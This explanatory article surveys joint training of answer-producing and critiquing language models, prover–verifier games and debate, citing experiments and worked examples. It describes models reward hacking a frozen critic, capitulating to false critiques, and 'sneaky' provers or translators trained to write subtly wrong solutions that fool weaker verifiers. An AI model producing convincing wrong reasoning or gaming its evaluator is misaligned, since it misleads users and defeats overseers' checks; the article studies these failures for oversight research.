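# Jointly training answer-producing and critiquing language models

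## The two roles, and what it means to train them together

Large language models can solve mathematics problems, write software and draft reports, but they make mistakes that a reader can easily miss. One remedy is to have a second model, or the same model with different instructions, critique an answer so that the first can try again. Developers can do this with existing models, or they can train the model that answers, the model that critiques, or both.

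Joint training means updating both roles in one process, at the same time or in turn, so that each learns from the other's current behaviour. Most experiments use open models with about 2 to 30 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

### One exchange

Suppose the task is to find the average speed of a train that covers 180 kilometres in 2 hours 15 minutes. The actor, the model that produces and revises answers, divides 180 by 2.15 and gets 83.7 km/h. The critic, the model that comments in words, writes that 15 minutes is a quarter of an hour, so the divisor should be 2.25. The actor then corrects its answer to 80 km/h. *ACC-Collab* (Estornell, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes this exchange as a loop. In every round after the first, the actor receives the task, its previous answer and the critic's feedback, and only its last answer counts. Other papers call the actor a prover,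 generator, solver, proposer or conversation agent.

A verifier marks an answer, or each of its steps, as correct or incorrect, or gives it a score. Here it might flag the step that turned 2 hours 15 minutes into 2.15, without advising how to fix it. A judge is a model or person whose verdict sets the training reward but who is not trained in the scheme. A frozen partner takes part in the exchange but receives no updates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an older technical sense of "critic", a network that outputs only a number predicting how much reward the actor can expect, with no comments.

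First-attempt accuracy is the share of answers that are correct before any critique. A repair is a wrong answer that becomes right after critique, as happened with the train answer. A capitulation is the loss of a right answer to a mistaken critique. For example, if the actor had begun with 80 and the critic had insisted on 2.15, the actor might have switched to 83.7.

Models that haven't been specially trained to respond to criticism often give in to it. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that false counter-claims from a user overturned between 13% and 27.5% of initially correct judgments, depending on the model. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), the experimenters told a chemistry model that its answer was wrong whether or not it was. The model gave up 22–32% of its correct answers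 and fixed about 6% of its wrong ones. *Seq@K* (2026) found that in longer tasks, a revision can make every requested change and still break something that was right before.

### Three training methods

In reinforcement learning, a model samples an answer, a program computes a reward, and an update makes high-reward answers more probable. When there is an answer key (a set of known correct answers), the reward can be computed directly from it. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model this way on mathematics, code and logic. Part of the reward depended on whether the final answer matched the key or the code passed test cases, and the rest depended on the format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company avoided reward models (networks trained to predict a score) for these tasks because it had seen models learn to get high scores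 without doing the task well, which is known as reward hacking. An answer key can be used to grade a verifier's verdicts directly, but it contains no correct critiques, so a critic's reward has to depend on what the actor does next.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, scores each sampled output against the other outputs for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from the output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets the direction and strength of the update. If one of four answers is right (reward 1) and three are wrong (reward 0), the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison.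 To keep training steady, GRPO caps how much a single update can exploit any one output and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. An older method, PPO, trains another network of similar size to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which saves memory but requires many samples per prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*). To train a critic with GRPO, developers sample several critiques of one answer and have the actor revise that answer using each one. The question, first answer and actor stay the same, so differences in reward reflect the critiques and some luck in the revisions.

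Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that it needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. For each pair it minimises

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) ] )

Here π(y) is the probability that the model assigns to output y, π_ref(y) is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before training, y⁺ is the preferred output and y⁻ is the rejected one. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. Minimising the loss raises the preferred output's probability relative to the rejected one's, and the pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on the update.

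The designer decides which outputs count as "preferred". *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) labels an actor's revision as preferred over its first answer, so the actor learns to write on the first try what it used to write only after a critique. DPO learns from a fixed batch of pairs, so a joint scheme that uses it has to collect a new batch when the partner model changes.

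### Reasons to train both

As an actor learns, its mistakes change. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on simulated shopping, household, science and search tasks. They had another model diagnose each failed attempt, and the typical diagnosis shifted between early and late training. When they froze the critic and changed nothing else, their 4-billion-parameter agent scored 85.75 instead of 91.25 on the household tasks and 68.58 instead of 82.88 on the science tasks. Plain GRPO, which has no critic, reached 87.50 and 79.14, so a frozen critic was worse than none on these two tasks. The frozen critic still beat plain GRPO on shopping and search, and with a 7-billion-parameter agent it did worse than plain GRPO only on the science tasks.

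*V1* (2026) gets closer to isolating the effect of timing. One model learned both to write programs and to compare candidate programs. One version practised comparing programs it had just written, and the other practised on programs that the untrained model had written beforehand. The first version did better on every benchmark. *CoVerRL* (2026) similarly found that with a frozen verifier, the actor's second answers were hardly better than its first.

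An actor can also learn to exploit a frozen critic. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) describes an actor trained on an arithmetic puzzle against a frozen critic that predicts a numerical score. The critic's score climbed from about 3 to over 80 while the actor's true success rate fell from 78% to 0%. Refitting the critic after every actor update kept its scores realistic. The paper's training method sends the critic's gradients directly into the actor, so the exploitation is probably more severe than it would be with written comments.

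A critique also has to suit the actor that receives it. A correct remark may be too abstract for a weak actor and redundant for a strong one, and in tests by Kim and colleagues, larger actors gained more from identical critiques. A critic's reward should therefore depend on the actor's subsequent revision.

### Reasons not to

These arguments support fitting the critic to the actor. They do not show that the two have to move together. A developer could finish the actor first and then train a critic on its remaining mistakes. *PRISMA* (2026), a question-answering system, does roughly this: a planner and a solver train separately, both freeze, and a third model then learns to check their work. The argument for doing so is statistical. Write G for the training signal that reaches the checker and Θ for the state of its partners. The law of total variance gives

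Var(G) = E[Var(G | Θ)] + Var(E[G | Θ])

With frozen partners, Θ is constant and the last term vanishes, so the critic learns from a less noisy signal. This doesn't guarantee a better team, because the actor never learns from the finished critic.

Joint training can also make performance worse. Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *JoMoHa*, studied a related pair of roles, in which one model writes a control program and another carries out household tasks under it. They trained the two in long alternating phases. Success rose from 83.0% to 90.5%, then fell to 78.5%, 48.5% and finally 31.5%. To find the cause, they tested one saved program with an earlier and a later version of the task model. The program lowered the earlier version's success rate by 4 points and the later version's by 17, so the two partners had become less compatible. But the task model's success rate without any program had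 also fallen, from 82.5% in the earlier version to 48.0% in the later one. Most of the decline was therefore in the task model itself, and a better partner could not have reversed it.

*CoVerRL* reports that when researchers ran an existing training recipe with majority votes instead of an answer key, the verifier learned to reject every solution. Balancing correct and incorrect examples, together with switching from PPO to GRPO, prevented this.

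The extra training time looks modest by comparison. Li and colleagues measured 11–25% more than plain GRPO, depending on the task. That figure leaves out the memory for a second model. In everyday use, each reviewed answer also needs at least two more generations, the critique and the revision.

A harder problem is that the reward may not track correctness. If a judge sets the reward, a convincing wrong answer scores as high as a right one. A critic rewarded for critiques that look good can likewise score well with plausible advice that does not work. Joint training may make this worse, since both roles adapt to the same evaluator. Li and colleagues warn that their critic could fit the evaluator's quirks and pass them on to the actor. DeepSeek-AI encountered a version of this problem with a single model and limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that training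 stage. An answer key removes most of the incentive to produce convincing but wrong final answers, but it does not check the accompanying explanation.

### The comparison that would isolate the effect

Measuring what joint training adds requires comparing four systems: one with neither role trained, one with only the actor trained, one with only the critic trained, and one with both trained. All four answer the same questions through the same exchange between actor and critic. Comparing the second and third systems with the first gives the gain from training each role alone. Comparing the fourth with the first shows whether the gain from training both is smaller or larger than the sum of those separate gains.

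Few papers run all four conditions. Wu and colleagues run all but the one with both roles untrained, although their second role writes programs rather than critiques. Training both roles gave a success rate of 97.0%. Training only the task model gave 90.5% with a frozen program writer and 89.5% with no program writer, and training only the program writer gave 80.5%. Joint training without the paper's four coordination measures gave 88.5%, below both results for training only the task model.

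Even a comparison of all four systems can't separate the benefit of training the two roles together from the benefit of training both. That requires a fifth system, in which the roles are trained separately and then combined, because it might do as well as the jointly trained one.

One of the three controls this comparison needs is equal compute. Training two roles takes more sampling and more updates than training one, so the single-role systems should get as much compute as the two-role system.

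Another check is a second attempt without a critique, because asking again can itself change the answer. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a study of reasoning about images, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol abandoned a correct answer on 12.79% of items when the experimenters merely asked for its final answer, while the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was indistinguishable from zero. A second attempt can also help by luck. Li and colleagues gave their agent the same number of fresh attempts with and without critiques. Fresh attempts alone raised the average reward by 0.23 to 0.81 points, while attempts after a critique raised it by 2.82 to 7.54. Kim and colleagues added a stricter check, in which the actor received a critique written for a different text. On a writing benchmark, the mismatched critique raised the score by 0.55 points, compared with 0.97 with no critique and 2.78 with the matching one.

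The last control is to repeat the training several times. Reinforcement learning can produce different results from different random starts, and a gap of one or two points may reflect only that variation. Error bars do not always capture it. Those that Kim and colleagues report come from three sets of outputs from one trained model, so they measure variation in sampling but not in training.

### A worked example with invented numbers

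A small model shows why the four systems can produce such different patterns. Let p be first-attempt accuracy. The critic raises a false alarm on a share f of right answers and detects an error in a share d of wrong ones. After a false alarm the actor capitulates with probability c, and after a correct detection it repairs the answer with probability r. If the actor leaves its answer alone whenever the critic finds no fault, then

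final accuracy = p(1 − f·c) + (1 − p)·d·r

The numbers below are invented. At the start, p = 0.6, f = 0.2, c = 0.3, d = 0.5 and r = 0.4. Right answers that survive contribute 56.4 percentage points and repairs contribute 8, for a final accuracy of 64.4%. Training the critic raises d to 0.8 and lowers f to 0.1. Training the actor could improve either its first attempts (p = 0.7) or its use of feedback (r = 0.6, c = 0.1).

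| Actor | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.4% | 71.0% |
| Trained for better first attempts | 71.8% | 77.5% |
| Trained to use feedback | 70.8% | 78.6% |

The trained critic alone adds 6.6 points, and better first attempts alone add 7.4. Together they add 13.1, less than the sum of 14.0. An actor that gets more answers right on the first attempt leaves fewer errors for the critic to find.

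Training the actor to use feedback adds 6.4 points alone and 14.2 with the trained critic, more than the 13.0-point sum of their separate gains. The formula multiplies detection by repair, so improving both adds an extra 2.4 points. Half of that is lost because an actor that seldom gives in to false alarms benefits less from a critic that raises fewer of them.

So the pattern depends on what the actor is taught. In a scheme such as that of Kim and colleagues, the DPO step mainly teaches the actor to write better first answers, so a result below the sum is to be expected and does not mean that joint training failed.

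This example optimistically assumes that the critic improves in both respects at once. If it only objected to more answers, d and f would both rise. With d = 0.8 and f = 0.5, final accuracy would be 63.8%, slightly worse than with the untrained critic.

The structure of the formula comes from research on models that revise their own answers. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) splits accuracy after revision into the share of right answers kept, which corresponds to 1 − f·c, and the share of wrong answers fixed, which corresponds to d·r. It reports both for older models on grade-school mathematics. Llama3-8B-Instruct kept 91.7% and fixed 44.9%, and its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo kept 96.8% and fixed 23.9%, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1% because it had so few wrong answers to fix that it lost more right answers than it gained.

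Revision helps only while (1 − p)·d·r exceeds p·f·c, and with the starting numbers above it breaks even at p = 0.769. An actor that began at 90% would drop to 86.6%. In a follow-up paper, *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that repeated rounds move accuracy towards the break-even point from either side, provided the two shares stay constant. Their predicted curves closely fitted five rounds of revision in the models they tested. If the same holds for an actor with a separate critic, better first attempts raise accuracy in the early rounds but leave the limit at 76.9%, while the trained critic in the example raises the limit to 91.4%.

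## Prover–verifier games: solutions that a weaker model can check

Someone who can't solve a problem may still be able to check a solution if its steps are clear. Prover–verifier games build on this by training the answer-producing model, the prover, to write solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, can check. They also train the verifier on wrong solutions written to pass its check. The prover writes one solution and the verifier scores it, with no critique or revision. The aim is to make solutions legible, meaning easy for a person or a weaker model to check for correctness.

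### The original game

Prover–verifier games are based on interactive proofs from complexity theory, in which a powerful prover that may be dishonest exchanges messages with a limited verifier that follows the rules. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) replaced both parties with small neural networks. The verifier earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers "yes", regardless of the correct answer. Their interests therefore align when the correct answer is yes and conflict when it is no.

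A good outcome is complete and sound. Completeness means that some prover can convince the verifier of every true "yes", and soundness means that no prover can get it to accept a false one. Both are needed because a verifier can achieve completeness alone by accepting everything, or soundness alone by rejecting everything.

Whether the game leads to such a verifier depends on who commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues analyzed eight orders of play to find their equilibria, the outcomes in which no player gains by changing strategy. If the verifier sees the question before it chooses a strategy, it can choose "always answer yes" or "always answer no" to suit that question, and it never needs to check anything. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to any information in the prover's messages, so the prover does best to send messages that carry none. If both commit at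 the same time, before seeing the question, a good protocol is an equilibrium, but so is a useless one in which the verifier ignores the prover. Every equilibrium is both complete and sound only when the verifier commits first, without knowing the question. A prover that faces a fixed and sound rule gains nothing from false proofs, so its best response is to supply true ones where they exist.

In one of their tests, a picture of 10 by 10 cells contained a small plus sign in one of two colours. The verifier had to say whether the plus had the target colour, but it could see only part of the picture. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus or, if the colour was wrong, of the patch that looked most like the target. The verifier learned to check that location itself. The researchers then froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it, and they also optimised the messages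 directly. At least 99% of the verifier's "yes" answers remained correct. Another verifier, trained with a prover that always shared its goal, accepted every false claim. Both verifiers had trained jointly with a prover, so the first verifier's robustness came from the conflict of interest with its prover.

The mathematical guarantee covers only provers that send a single message and always send the same one for a given question. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) proved that without these restrictions an equilibrium may be unsound and a sound protocol may not be an equilibrium. They restored the match between equilibria and sound protocols with a game in which the verifier can ask questions over several turns and each player's loss depends on its worst case instead of its average.

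### The version for language models

According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), machine learning researchers have mainly used these games to train models. The first large experiment of this kind with language models was OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), in which a prover wrote full solutions to mathematics problems and a verifier estimated whether each answer was right. In its "helpful" role, the prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role, it earned reward for incorrect solutions that did.

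Completeness now requires the helpful prover to solve every problem correctly and the verifier to accept all of those solutions. Soundness requires the verifier to reject every wrong solution that any prover of the same model family could write. Soundness is limited to one family because a developer needs to know whether to trust a particular kind of model, not every possible prover.

The main theorem states that the players are at a verifier-first equilibrium exactly when both properties hold. When they do, no player gains by changing strategy. The verifier makes no errors, so it cannot improve. The helpful prover already earns the maximum reward. The sneaky prover earns little because every wrong solution scores zero, but it would earn even less for a correct one.

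Suppose instead that the players have reached an equilibrium and that the verifier makes no errors on the solutions it receives. If the helpful prover got some problem wrong, it could get a higher reward by switching to a right answer. If the verifier would score some wrong solution above zero, the sneaky prover could gain by switching to that solution. At an equilibrium no player can gain by switching, so both properties must hold.

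Real models violate most of the assumptions behind this argument. The theorem allows the prover to be any fixed mapping from problems to solutions, whereas a language model samples its output at random and can represent only some mappings. The theorem also requires each prover to find its best response, which reinforcement learning does not guarantee. The proof assumes that some verifier can reach zero error, a demanding assumption for a model chosen because it is weak. Kirchner and colleagues therefore settled for approximate versions, with a helpful prover that is usually right and a verifier that usually accepts its correct solutions and withstands a limited set of attacks.

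In both the theorem and training, a solution counts as correct if its final number matches the answer key, even if the reasoning is faulty.

### One round of training

The experiments used grade-school word problems, plus 100,000 more generated by ChatGPT. The researchers trained the prover on one half of the problems and the verifier on the other. Both models belonged to the GPT-4 family. In the main run, the verifier's pretraining used a thousandth as much compute as the prover's.

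Each round starts with the verifier. The original prover and the provers from all earlier rounds supply solutions, half of them correct and half wrong. The verifier gives each solution a score V, which can be any number, and training minimises

loss = −log σ( V(correct solution) − V(wrong solution) ) + λ·V²

The first term shrinks as the verifier scores correct solutions further above wrong ones. The second keeps the scores centred on zero. Without it, the verifier could add any constant to all its scores for a problem without changing the first term.

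The verifier's weights then stay fixed while the prover trains by reinforcement learning, using PPO. One language model acts as both the helpful and the sneaky prover, depending on the prompt. The helpful prompt asks for a detailed explanation of the solution. The sneaky prompt also asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer. The reward depends on the verifier's score and on whether the answer suits the role, meaning correct for the helpful prover and wrong for the sneaky one. In the main run, training stops when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The prover's solutions are then added to the verifier's training data for the next round, so the same trick should not work again.

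Both models return to their original weights at the start of every round, and only the growing collection of solutions used to train the verifier carries over. The verifier also gets the same amount of training each round, which makes verifiers from different rounds easier to compare.

### Three rewards for the prover

Kirchner and colleagues tried three ways of combining correctness with the verifier's score into a reward. The most successful, which they call signed relative convincingness, first subtracts from each solution's score the average score of the solutions sampled for the same problem and role. A solution at or below the average gets a reward of −1, regardless of its answer. A solution above the average gets its adjusted score if its answer suits the role and the negative of that score otherwise.

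Under the gated reward, a solution earns the verifier's score if its answer fits the role, and −2 otherwise. The third reward is the verifier's score, without any roles.

The table shows the three rewards for four solutions from a helpful prover. The scores are invented. They average zero, so the adjustment leaves them unchanged.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Signed reward | Gated reward | Score-only reward |
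|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Right but unconvincing | −0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Wrong but convincing | 0.6 | −0.6 | −2 | 0.6 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1.4 | −1 | −2 | −1.4 |

The theorem requires every answer that suits the role to receive a higher reward than every answer that doesn't. The gated reward meets this condition, but the signed reward doesn't, because it gives a right but unconvincing solution a lower reward than a wrong but convincing one, as the table shows. The signed reward still worked better. With the gated reward, the sneaky prover needed fewer training steps to beat the verifier in round 3 than in round 1, so the verifier was not steadily becoming harder to fool.

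The likely reason is that, with the gated reward, the sneaky prover gains from being wrong even when its solution is unconvincing. It quickly learns to give wrong answers and develops a distinct style, which the verifier can recognise without finding the error. With the signed reward, the sneaky prover gains from a wrong solution only if it is also more convincing than average, which keeps the two roles more similar.

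A small extra experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained a tiny model to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. With the signed reward, it separated them almost perfectly at the end of the first round but did no better than chance in the last. With the gated reward, it could separate them throughout. The researchers say they had not tuned the gated version as carefully.

The score-only reward made later verifiers harder to exploit by the same method, but only sometimes improved their resistance to the other two kinds of attack. How well people judged the solutions did not change significantly, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

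### What people could check

In the main human study, 75 contractors judged solutions to test problems. They had 45 seconds per solution, with no calculator or scratch paper, and didn't learn whether their verdicts were right. Each saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from different models and rounds. After excluding four contractors who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgments.

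Some of the solutions came from a prover trained only for correctness. This prover became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. Contractors took longer to judge them than solutions from the starting model and, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), made nearly twice as many errors. The contractors' accuracy fell most on problems that the prover could not reliably solve, where a check matters most.

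The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge with each round, and contractors spent less time on them. By the last round, accuracy had risen and the solutions were as legible as, but no clearer than, those of the starting model, which had trained on human-written mathematics.

The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In OpenAI's example from round 1, the sneaky prover gets Shawna's age right but then writes that 5 times 9 is 36. By round 3 its arithmetic is right, but it multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and gets 75. GPT-4's ratings of short passages fit this pattern. The worst passage in a wrong solution stayed very poor in every round, but the average passage improved, so the errors became more isolated.

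People also seemed to find the later sneaky solutions harder to judge, a result that the paper's abstract presents without qualification. It comes from an earlier pilot in which ten contractors had a minute to judge each solution. They judged the rounds in order over about a month, and Kirchner and colleagues say that learning and fatigue may have flawed the study. Fatigue could explain why the later solutions seemed harder, but learning could not, because it would have made them easier to judge.

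### Attacks and verifier sizes

To test soundness, the researchers trained new provers that played only the sneaky role and shared no weights with a helpful one. They trained these attackers with each of the three rewards against verifiers from five successive rounds. Later verifiers generally took more training steps to fool, and larger verifiers took longer to fool than smaller ones. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack on verifiers from after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, attackers using the signed and score-only rewards kept finding exploits until round 4. These tests don't establish soundness in the strict sense, which requires resisting every possible attacker, because they cover only attackers trained with these three rewards.

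The game worked similarly for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. It failed outside that range. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the provers wrote repetitive nonsense. One answer to the problem about Shawna's father contained repeated promises to define "useful concepts", turned the ages into dollars and ended with 385. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor, and the verifier didn't become more robust.

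Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the smallest verifier could not follow the mathematics, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. They could not rule out poorly chosen training settings. If their explanation is right, a developer would need to find a suitable gap between the two models for each new task.

### Training only one role

The prover trained for correctness, a setup in which only the actor learns, was more accurate than the helpful prover but harder to check. The comparison slightly favors the helpful prover on legibility, because an earlier, less accurate version of the other prover would have been easier to check. The researchers considered stopping that prover's training early but knew of no principled way to choose when. Comparing the two provers at equal accuracy would have been more informative.

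The first-round verifier shows the effect of training only the verifier. It trained on solutions from the original prover and none from a sneaky prover. Attackers beat it sooner than they beat later verifiers. Every verifier starts from the same weights and receives the same amount of training, so the difference must come from the solutions it trained on. This is good evidence that training against an opponent that keeps adapting improves a verifier, although producing the opponent's solutions takes several rounds of extra compute.

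Comparing the helpful provers from different rounds gives a partial test of training against a frozen partner. The first trained against the initial verifier, and later ones trained against verifiers whose training had included sneaky solutions. The later provers were more accurate and more legible. But they also tended to train for longer, because a round ended only when the sneaky prover caught up, which took more steps as the verifiers improved. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from the additional training.

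Hammond and Adam-Day compared verifiers trained with a prover to one trained alone. The verifiers had to decide whether a Python program met its specification, and half the programs contained a small planted bug. The prover was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the verifier was the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Over eight rounds, both trained on exchanges in which the verifier had reached the right verdict. Verifiers trained with a prover were more accurate than the one trained alone, by up to about 11%.

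The lone verifier, however, initially rejected too many programs, and training on its own successes made this worse. When the experimenters replaced some of its guesses with the true labels, its accuracy rose considerably, while that of the verifiers with provers changed little. Part of their original advantage therefore came from comparison with a poorly trained baseline. The lone verifier also had no prover during the test, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of training with a prover from the benefit of having one at test time.

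### The legibility tax

The legibility tax is the accuracy lost by making solutions easier to check. OpenAI states that the game kept half of the accuracy gain achieved by training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% for the game and 80% for correctness-only training. Together, these figures imply a starting accuracy of about 40%.

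More recent models show a similar but weaker tension. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected about 84,000 reasoning traces from 12 open models. They gave two much smaller models increasingly long openings of the correct traces and recorded how often the small models then reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but came eleventh in helpfulness. A model can evidently be both accurate and helpful to a weaker one, though, since Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 came first and third in helpfulness with 70% accuracy, behind only the two GPT-OSS models in accuracy.

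On mathematics problems with planted errors, a small model that looked for mistakes raised fewer false alarms on traces from the models that ranked high in this kind of helpfulness. On graduate-level science questions, the relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, probably because the small models lacked the knowledge to check the facts. Roytburg and colleagues compared finished models and did not train any for legibility, so their results cannot show that such training would improve checking.

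### Separating the solver from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their game exaggerated the legibility tax, because the model had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution. Kim and Lee built such a system. They train a solver for correctness and then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's solutions for the verifier, and only the translator and the verifier take part in the game.

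The translator again has two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer. The sneaky translator receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. Kim and Lee also relax completeness so that the verifier must accept the faithful translator's solution whenever the answer is correct, but the answer doesn't always have to be correct. They prove that a verifier-first equilibrium exists exactly when the translator is always faithful and the verifier is complete and sound.

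When the solver gets a problem wrong, a faithful translator has to present the wrong answer, and the theoretical game rewards it for doing so convincingly. In training, Kim and Lee reverse the sign of above-average scores in these cases, so a translation that scores v earns −v, while any translation with a below-average score earns −2. They sample four translations at a time and scale the scores to a standard deviation of one, so v can never exceed about 1.7. A convincing translation of a wrong answer therefore still earns more than an unconvincing one, although the reward is highest just above the average.

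The experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and the translator and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier, on 16,000 grade-school problems. After eight rounds, accuracy on 1,024 test problems was as follows.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and the difference in accuracy between 57.0% and 56.9% is about one problem. This was almost inevitable, because the translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. Whether the translations are easier to check is a harder question.

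The 22.3% result probably overstates the legibility tax. Kim and Lee ran their own version of the ordinary game, with different models, a different verifier loss and a sneaky prover that had access to the correct answer. The helpful prover started at 9.6% and had no separate phase of training for correctness. Its training ended in round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. Kim and Lee suggest that the helpful prover may also have done worse because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

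The researchers did not test legibility with people, but they report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more steps to succeed in the second round than in the first. They also did not measure whether the trained translator's solutions were easier to check than those of an untrained model given the same prompt, so how much the game itself contributed is unknown.

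One of the published examples gives reason for caution. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The solver correctly adds 42 and 126 to get 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculates 126 for today, leaves out the addition and ends with 168. The sneaky translator shows the same steps and ends with 126. A reader who trusted the written steps would find more support for the wrong answer than for the right one.

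## Debate training: a proposer and a critic before a fixed judge

In a prover–verifier game, the weaker model has to learn to find errors itself. In debate, a second strong model looks for the errors and argues against the first model's answer. A judge, which stays fixed throughout training and doesn't need to know the answer, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each debater earns reward for winning.

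In most of the experiments below, a proposer (the actor) writes a solution and a critic attacks it. The proposer may defend its solution but never revises it, so the measure of success is first-attempt accuracy.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and the agents improve through self-play, as Go programs do. After training, nobody has to run the debate, because users need only the opening answer.

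In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob debate where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge now has to settle only one small claim instead of comparing every destination. The full case for an answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but if both agents always choose their best argument, a single path through it is evidence about the whole tree.

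Counting prime numbers shows how much work this can save the judge. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to say how many fall in each half of the range. If she correctly counts four below 8, she must claim three from 8 to 15, where there are only two. Bob points to that half, and she has to split it again. After four splits she is defending a claim about one number, perhaps that 15 is prime, which the judge can check. A range of a billion numbers would take about 30 splits. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false half to point to.

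Irving and colleagues generalise this with a result from complexity theory. Let H be a judge that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its work grows only moderately with the length of the question q. Alice wins a debate with perfect play exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, she can open with a statement x₀ and then answer whatever Bob replies, at every turn, so that the judge finally says yes. Without debaters, such a judge can answer only questions in the class P. With one agent supplying evidence, it can answer those in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. With a debate of polynomial length, it can answer all those in PSPACE, the problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, though possibly only in a very long time.

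The theorem assumes perfect play and a judge that follows its rules without error. For real models and people, the proposal rests on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully, which Irving and colleagues call an empirical question. Training may also fail to find the good strategies. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents in a related game where an estimator assesses a prover's claims. The agents settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information.

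### Debates about short stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gave the first evidence that training language models to debate can help a judge. An attempt at Anthropic in 2023 had found no significant gain. Two copies of Llama3-8B defended opposite answers to a question about a short story, and the judge could see only the parts of the story they quoted. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo on human verdicts to serve as the judge. They then trained the debaters with a form of DPO that used the judge's confidence to compare two speeches for the same side.

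The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points during training. It did not rise when the researchers instead trained a single "consultant" to argue for an assigned answer without an opponent. But refutation contributed little. Averaged over training, the judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% when it read arguments from two consultants that hadn't seen each other's. The experiment also couldn't show whether debate improves a model's own answers, because the researchers assigned each debater its answer.

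### Propose, critique, decide

Lennie Wells, Joan Velja, Shi Feng and Jacob Pfau (2026) let the proposer choose its answer. In their two-turn protocol, the proposer solves a problem, the critic responds and the judge decides whether the solution is valid. The four-turn protocol adds a rebuttal from the proposer and a closing statement from the critic.

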